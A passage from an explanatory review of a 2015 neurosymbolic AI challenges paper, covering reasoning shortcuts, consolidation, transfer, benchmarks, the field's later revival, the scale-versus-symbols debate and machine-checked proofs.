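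*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes another failure. A rule of the form "if P, then Q" holds whenever P is false, so a network can satisfy "if there is a pedestrian, stop" by never reporting a pedestrian, without learning anything about stopping. That paper applies its remedy to the logic program, while *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) proposes prototypes, which are reference examples that tie each concept to the right kind of image. Labelling the concepts directly also helps, but it is expensive and slow. Marconato and colleagues say that finding an effective remedy that needs little labelling is an open problem.

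### Consolidation

The 2015 paper's section on consolidation starts from Learning to Reason, a framework that Khardon and Roth introduced in 1997. The learner builds a knowledge base from examples of which combinations of true and false satisfy a logical expression, then answers queries. It succeeds if it meets Valiant's standard of being "probably approximately correct", which requires that a low error rate be very likely given enough examples. D'Avila Garcez and colleagues thought the approach was far from practical. A major obstacle was examples that give values for only part of the input, a problem Silver had raised at the seminar.

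In *A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, He and Li (2025) apply the same standard to a different gap in the data. Their learner is given the images and the answer but not the concepts in between. They prove that it can learn the concepts if and only if exactly one assignment is consistent with the examples and rules. The two original sums leave 60 consistent assignments, and more images of the same sums would not reduce that number. Adding the two extra sums makes the task learnable.

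He and Li assume that the network already groups images of the same digit together. Pretraining makes this plausible but doesn't guarantee it. If the assumption holds, neurosymbolic researchers have partly met the theoretical side of the challenge themselves. The theorem doesn't cover inputs with missing values, so the 2015 paper's question remains open.

Lamb and his co-authors suggested lifelong learning, in which a system goes through many tasks and stores what it learns from each without losing the rest. Shortcuts, where a system gets the right answers using the wrong concepts, make this harder. Marconato and colleagues imagine a driving system that confuses pedestrians with red lights. The mistake does no harm while the rule is to stop for either. If someone then adds stop signs and a rule to stop for those, the network may confuse those with red lights as well. Neurosymbolic systems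 have struggled with sequences of tasks for this reason. Takemura and colleagues note that shortcuts persisted across tasks, so the systems needed explicit rehearsal of the concepts. Consolidation remains an open problem. Lamb and his co-authors worried about how to store knowledge compactly, but a system can also attach the knowledge it stores to the wrong concepts.

### Transfer

The 2015 paper uses "transfer" to mean carrying insights between domains by analogy, which is more ambitious than reusing a network on a similar task. People can understand an atom by comparing it to the solar system, with electrons in the place of planets, although the two have almost nothing in common except how their parts are related. Most computer models of analogy worked on explicit logical descriptions, which somebody had to write first. The hope was that networks could pass on insights this way, so that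 later networks would not have to start afresh. The paper left open two basic questions: how to implement analogy in a network, and how a network could discover that two domains are analogous when nobody has described either in symbols.

Neurosymbolic systems can fail at even modest transfer. Marconato and colleagues take the driving network that confuses pedestrians with red lights and give it the rules for an ambulance, which may cross a red light in an emergency. The network then drives on when there are people in the road, even though the streets and concepts are the same and only one rule has changed. A system that misassigns its concepts here cannot be expected to match the parts of an atom to the parts of the solar system, so transfer remains an open problem for neurosymbolic systems.

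### Application and its yardsticks

"Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning: Contributions and Challenges" cites working applications, including the driving simulator and software verification, and predicts more in social robotics, health, genomics, and video and audio analysis. It names language understanding as the ultimate goal. The big advances in that area came from transformers trained on large amounts of text, without built-in logic.

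Lamb and his co-authors wanted researchers to compare systems on accuracy, efficiency and the readability of the knowledge. Marconato and colleagues have since compared four families of neurosymbolic systems. Some of these systems add up the probabilities of all possible combinations of concepts, which is exact but slow. Others consider only the most likely combination, which can be faster but makes training more likely to get stuck on a poor solution. The comparison describes differences in efficiency and in whether the outputs are certain to obey the rules, but gives no figures. It treats readability as a benefit that all four families share and doesn't score it. The application challenge is partly met, since the systems exist but this comparison doesn't measure all three qualities.

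Measuring all three would still miss shortcuts. The driving network that confuses pedestrians with red lights is accurate and may well be fast, and its explanation, that it stopped because of a red light, is readable but false. To catch this, a test has to compare the network's concepts with the correct ones. In 2024, Bortolotti and colleagues released rsbench, a benchmark collection with tasks built for this purpose. One of its measures, concept collapse, detects a network that merges several concepts into one, but it can't detect a network that has swapped 0 and 1.

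## The paper's place in the revival of neurosymbolic AI

Between 2017 and 2020, Lamb co-wrote four more overviews of the field. They show which parts of the 2015 agenda its authors kept, and how their reasons for pursuing it changed.

Besold, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues wrote the first, a long survey from 2017. Five of its fourteen authors, including Lamb, had also co-written the 2015 paper. They cite the earlier list of challenges and add eleven topics, including a proof theory for neural networks, the automation of scientific method and models of emotion. Knowledge extraction stays on the list, for networks with "thousands of neurones". They also propose a possible "killer application", in which neural networks would handle images, existing symbolic systems would handle text, and a neural-symbolic system would join the two. This proposal soon became outdated because language models took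 over text processing without using a symbolic system.

### How explanation moved to the front

d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2015) mention explanation near the end, in a short list of the advantages of neural-symbolic systems. The others are that these systems need no prior assumptions and offer comprehensive models of cognition. The words "trust" and "accountability" don't appear in the paper. d'Avila Garcez, Gori and colleagues (2019), in *Neural-Symbolic Computing*, open with worries about interpretability and accountability, and mention the alarm that Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking had expressed about AI. The most likely reason for the change is the success of deep learning, because researchers in a small field who couldn't match its results could still offer to make them understandable.

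However, the field began to emphasize explanation when its own methods of producing explanations weren't keeping up with newer networks. In the same paper, Lamb and his co-authors concede that the older, exhaustive methods of extracting rules don't scale to current networks. In one kind of deep network, extraction worked well on the first layer but lost accuracy on the higher ones.

d'Avila Garcez and colleagues also report a change of direction in 2019. Researchers had moved away from making networks carry out logical reasoning, and towards combining learning with reasoning, sometimes in loose hybrids whose neural and symbolic parts exchange results. Lamb's modal networks still appear, but alongside many newer methods. One of these, Logic Tensor Networks, makes a logical rule part of the error that training reduces. With the rule "horses are animals", training penalises the network for calling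 something a horse but not an animal.

*Graph Neural Networks Meet Neural-Symbolic Computing* (Lamb, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2020), the only one of the four overviews with Lamb as first author, comes closer to the old problem of variables. A graph neural network works on a set of objects and the links between them. It repeatedly updates each object's list of numbers using those of its neighbours, so information travels further with every round. The same update rule applies to every object, so a new horse needs only a new point in the graph, whereas in connectionist modal logic a new world needed a new network.

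Lamb and his co-authors suggest exploring this property as a way for networks to handle variables. One of their examples is a network that Lamb helped develop for the travelling salesperson problem, which involves finding the shortest route through a set of cities. The network learned from a single yes-or-no answer per example, indicating whether a route within a given length existed. The researchers could then estimate the length of the shortest route by searching for the length at which the network's prediction switched.

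In December 2020, d'Avila Garcez and Lamb released *Neurosymbolic AI: The 3rd Wave*. They chose the single word "neurosymbolic" to signal that the field had matured. They kept Valiant's challenge, the emphasis on modular networks and the goal of extracting knowledge from large networks, and added a dialogue in which a user and a network question each other. They also asked researchers to measure fidelity, meaning how closely an explanation matches what the network does. An explanation can look excellent and still describe the network wrongly, and they report that LIME, a popular explanation tool, can have very low fidelity.

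They also backed away from one of the 2015 paper's main claims, that the field had overcome McCarthy's "propositional fixation". Nobody had represented full first-order logic in a network, and they now wrote that this "reinforces John McCarthy's claim that neural networks are essentially propositional". In *Neurosymbolic AI*, d'Avila Garcez (2025) suggested that the fixation might be a theoretical limit of networks that learn from data, and perhaps the source of their efficiency.

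Lamb argued for explainability in November 2025, in a talk announced as UC Santa Cruz's *CSE Colloquium* (2025). In his abstract, he calls the lack of explainability and semantics the main criticism of neural learning. He argues that safety-critical applications need both and that logic-based methods provide them. He adds that several corporations had recently announced products based on neurosymbolic methods. By then he was vice president of research at the Catholic Institute of Technology and had managed AI and machine learning at Boeing.

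### How much the paper mattered

Citations in later overviews give a rough idea of the paper's influence. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb cite it once, in a group of five works on how networks correspond to logic. Lamb and colleagues cite it as a recent survey and as a source on the limits of reasoning inside networks. The 2019 paper doesn't cite it, and d'Avila Garcez, the 2015 paper's first author, doesn't include it among the 35 works he lists in 2025. De Smet and De Raedt (2025) begin *Defining Neurosymbolic AI* by citing nine works as signs of interest in the field, including the 2017 survey, the 2019 paper and *The 3rd Wave*, but not the 2015 paper, which De Raedt co-wrote.

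Each of these works shares at least one author with the 2015 paper, so the sample probably overstates its influence. Even so, its authors often cite the later surveys instead. It looks like an early statement of an agenda that people came to know from other texts.

None of these works credits the paper with the revival. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb call the AAAI conference of February 2020 a turning point. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman said there, in a conversation with the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, that slow, deliberate thinking involves manipulating symbols. In another session, the computer scientist Henry Kautz presented a classification of neurosymbolic systems, and David Cox, director of a joint MIT and IBM laboratory, gave a keynote on the subject. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb also point to deep learning's achievements and weaknesses, such as its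 need for huge amounts of data, and these are more plausible causes of the revival than a four-page paper.

The NeSy meetings grew with the field. The 17th, held near Siena in July 2023, was still a workshop but now lasted three days. The 19th, held in Santa Cruz in 2025, was an international conference. Garcez, Besold and Hitzler, who co-wrote the 2015 paper, were still active in the series. Garcez and Besold helped edit the 2023 proceedings, and Hitzler helped edit those for 2025. De Smet and De Raedt also mention a dedicated journal and summer schools.

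### Whether learning at scale was enough

The ten authors judged in 2015 that the representations deep networks learn were not yet useful for reasoning. Half of them later helped to report early evidence against this. Besold, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues described a system that completes visual analogies. Given two related images and a third, it produces the fourth. One network maps images to points in a space where ordinary mathematical operations can capture the relation, and a second network turns the result back into an image. They also described a group of networks that learned to communicate well enough to solve two classic logic riddles, at least with a limited number of players.

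Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known explanation of why such systems kept improving. His "bitter lesson" is that general methods that use more computation have repeatedly beaten methods that rely on human knowledge. Scientific American quotes him as saying that adding a symbolic, more hand-crafted element is "probably a mistake". It also reports that LeCun has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with how neural networks learn.

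Sutton's case has become strong since 2015, above all in language understanding. In 2020, d'Avila Garcez and Lamb advised against "monoblock" networks with millions of parameters because they considered modularity too important to lose, but the language models that followed had billions of parameters. De Raedt concedes part of the point in AIhub's *Interview with Luc De Raedt* (2025), saying he never believed he would live to see programs written as well as language models now write them.

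He still wants to combine the approaches. He thinks a system that joins neural networks to logic should include each as a special case, and that most existing combinations lose one of the two. He also admits that combining logic, probability and neural networks in full generality takes a great deal of computation, so he favours systems built for specific tasks.

d'Avila Garcez goes further and writes that the "scale is all you need" approach has failed. He means that it has produced neither reliable systems nor artificial general intelligence, which he understands as the ability to adapt to new problems from a few examples. His main argument concerns errors that build up. A language model chooses one word after another, each choice depending on the last, so small mistakes can compound. Suppose that each step of an argument has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. An argument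 of 100 steps will then be free of mistakes only 37% of the time. His remedy is to extract rules from the network, reason with them exactly, and put the results back into a smaller network.

Exact reasoning prevents mistakes in applying the extracted rules, but the rules only approximate what the network has learned. If each rule is wrong in 1% of cases, the errors still compound over a chain of 100 rules. D'Avila Garcez also calls extraction the main bottleneck, and says that extracting knowledge from large language models is daunting, "if not impossible". He hopes to avoid this by extracting from small parts of a network while it is still in training. His alternative to scale therefore depends on a problem that the 2015 paper listed and that nobody has fully solved.

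In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, at the AAAI conference in January 2026, Belle and Marcus also argued against relying on scale alone, citing large models' persistent trouble with reliable symbolic reasoning. Gary Marcus reports more concrete evidence in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*. In one experiment, a hybrid of a neural network and a symbolic planner succeeded in 95% of attempts at a three-block task based on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, while the best purely neural robot model managed 34%. With four blocks, a version none of the systems had seen before, the hybrid succeeded in 78% of attempts and the neural models failed completely. The hybrid also used far less energy. But the puzzle is close to ideal for a planner, because it has a few exact rules that a programmer can write down. The experiment shows that symbols help when the rules are known, but it provides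 little evidence about other tasks.

### Machine-checked proofs as a test case

In his interview with AIhub at the 2025 IJCAI conference in Montreal, De Raedt said it would be "cool" to build reliable proof systems that combine the power of language models with the guarantees of logic, but that this wasn't happening yet. That December, d'Avila Garcez pointed to something close: a language model paired with a proof assistant, which is a program that checks every step of a proof by fixed rules. His example is a system that Thomas Hubert and colleagues described in *Nature* in November 2025. It learned through reinforcement learning, improving by trial and reward, and it reasons at the level of the mathematical Olympiads, competitions for the best school students.

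The 2015 judgement no longer holds for a system like this, because whatever representations the network has learned are useful for hard mathematical reasoning. Sutton's supporters can add that reinforcement learning is the kind of general method he recommends. Supporters of integration can answer that a language model's proof is worth little until something reliable has checked it, and that the checker is a symbolic system. Both points are correct, so whether the result counts as a success for neurosymbolic AI depends on how one defines the term.

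De Smet and De Raedt use a strict definition. They start from *The 3rd Wave*, where d'Avila Garcez and Lamb focus on research that integrates network learning with symbolic knowledge and logical reasoning "in a principled way", and they turn this into mathematics. When there are finitely many possibilities, their formula comes down to a sum:

F(φ) = Σ l(φ, ω) · b(φ, ω)

Here φ is a logical rule and ω assigns true or false to each statement in it. In the simplest case, l is 1 if the rule holds under ω and 0 if it doesn't, and b is the probability that a neural network gives to ω. The sum runs over every ω. Their example is the rule that someone is happy only if they have coffee or a publication, applied to a picture from a camera in a mathematics department. Suppose the network gives happiness a probability of 0.8, coffee 0.5 and a publication 0.2, all independent. The rule fails in only one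 of the eight possible cases, when the person is happy and has neither. That case has a probability of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32, so the rule holds with a probability of 0.68. Training can then adjust the network to raise this probability, so the logic shapes what the network learns. De Smet and De Raedt fit 26 existing systems into their general formula.

A language model paired with a proof assistant doesn't naturally fit the narrow meaning of "neurosymbolic", because the proof assistant accepts or rejects a proof without weighing possibilities by the confidence the network assigns them. De Raedt told AIhub that he usually prefers the narrow meaning, so by his standard the pairing is probably not neurosymbolic, even though it comes close to what he had wished for.

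Other definitions include a language model whose proofs are reliably checked. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021) covers any work that combines the neural and symbolic traditions "for added value", and such a check clearly adds value. Belle and Marcus call the field a "broad church". Kautz's classification is broader still, because its first type is ordinary deep learning with symbols as input and output. On that reading every language model is already neurosymbolic, so Sutton and his opponents would have nothing to disagree about.

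Garcez and Lamb are less strict than De Smet and De Raedt make them sound. In 2020 they focused on principled integration but also embraced hybrids, and they acknowledged a tension between integration and practical value. Garcez denies that handling symbols makes a language model neurosymbolic, but in 2025 he counted a language model paired with a proof assistant as a neurosymbolic hybrid. Such a hybrid is still very different from the networks that he and Lamb built, in which the logic determined the weights.

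Machine-checked proofs also challenge the argument that symbolic methods can explain their answers. De Raedt told AIhub that in symbolic methods the proof is, in a sense, the explanation. In 2020, d'Avila Garcez and Lamb conceded that a large knowledge base, taken as a whole, may be no easier to explain than a large network, but argued that it still has an advantage in single cases because it gives a trace of the steps behind each answer. That advantage shrinks as the trace gets longer, and a proof assistant can establish that a theorem is true without helping anyone understand why.
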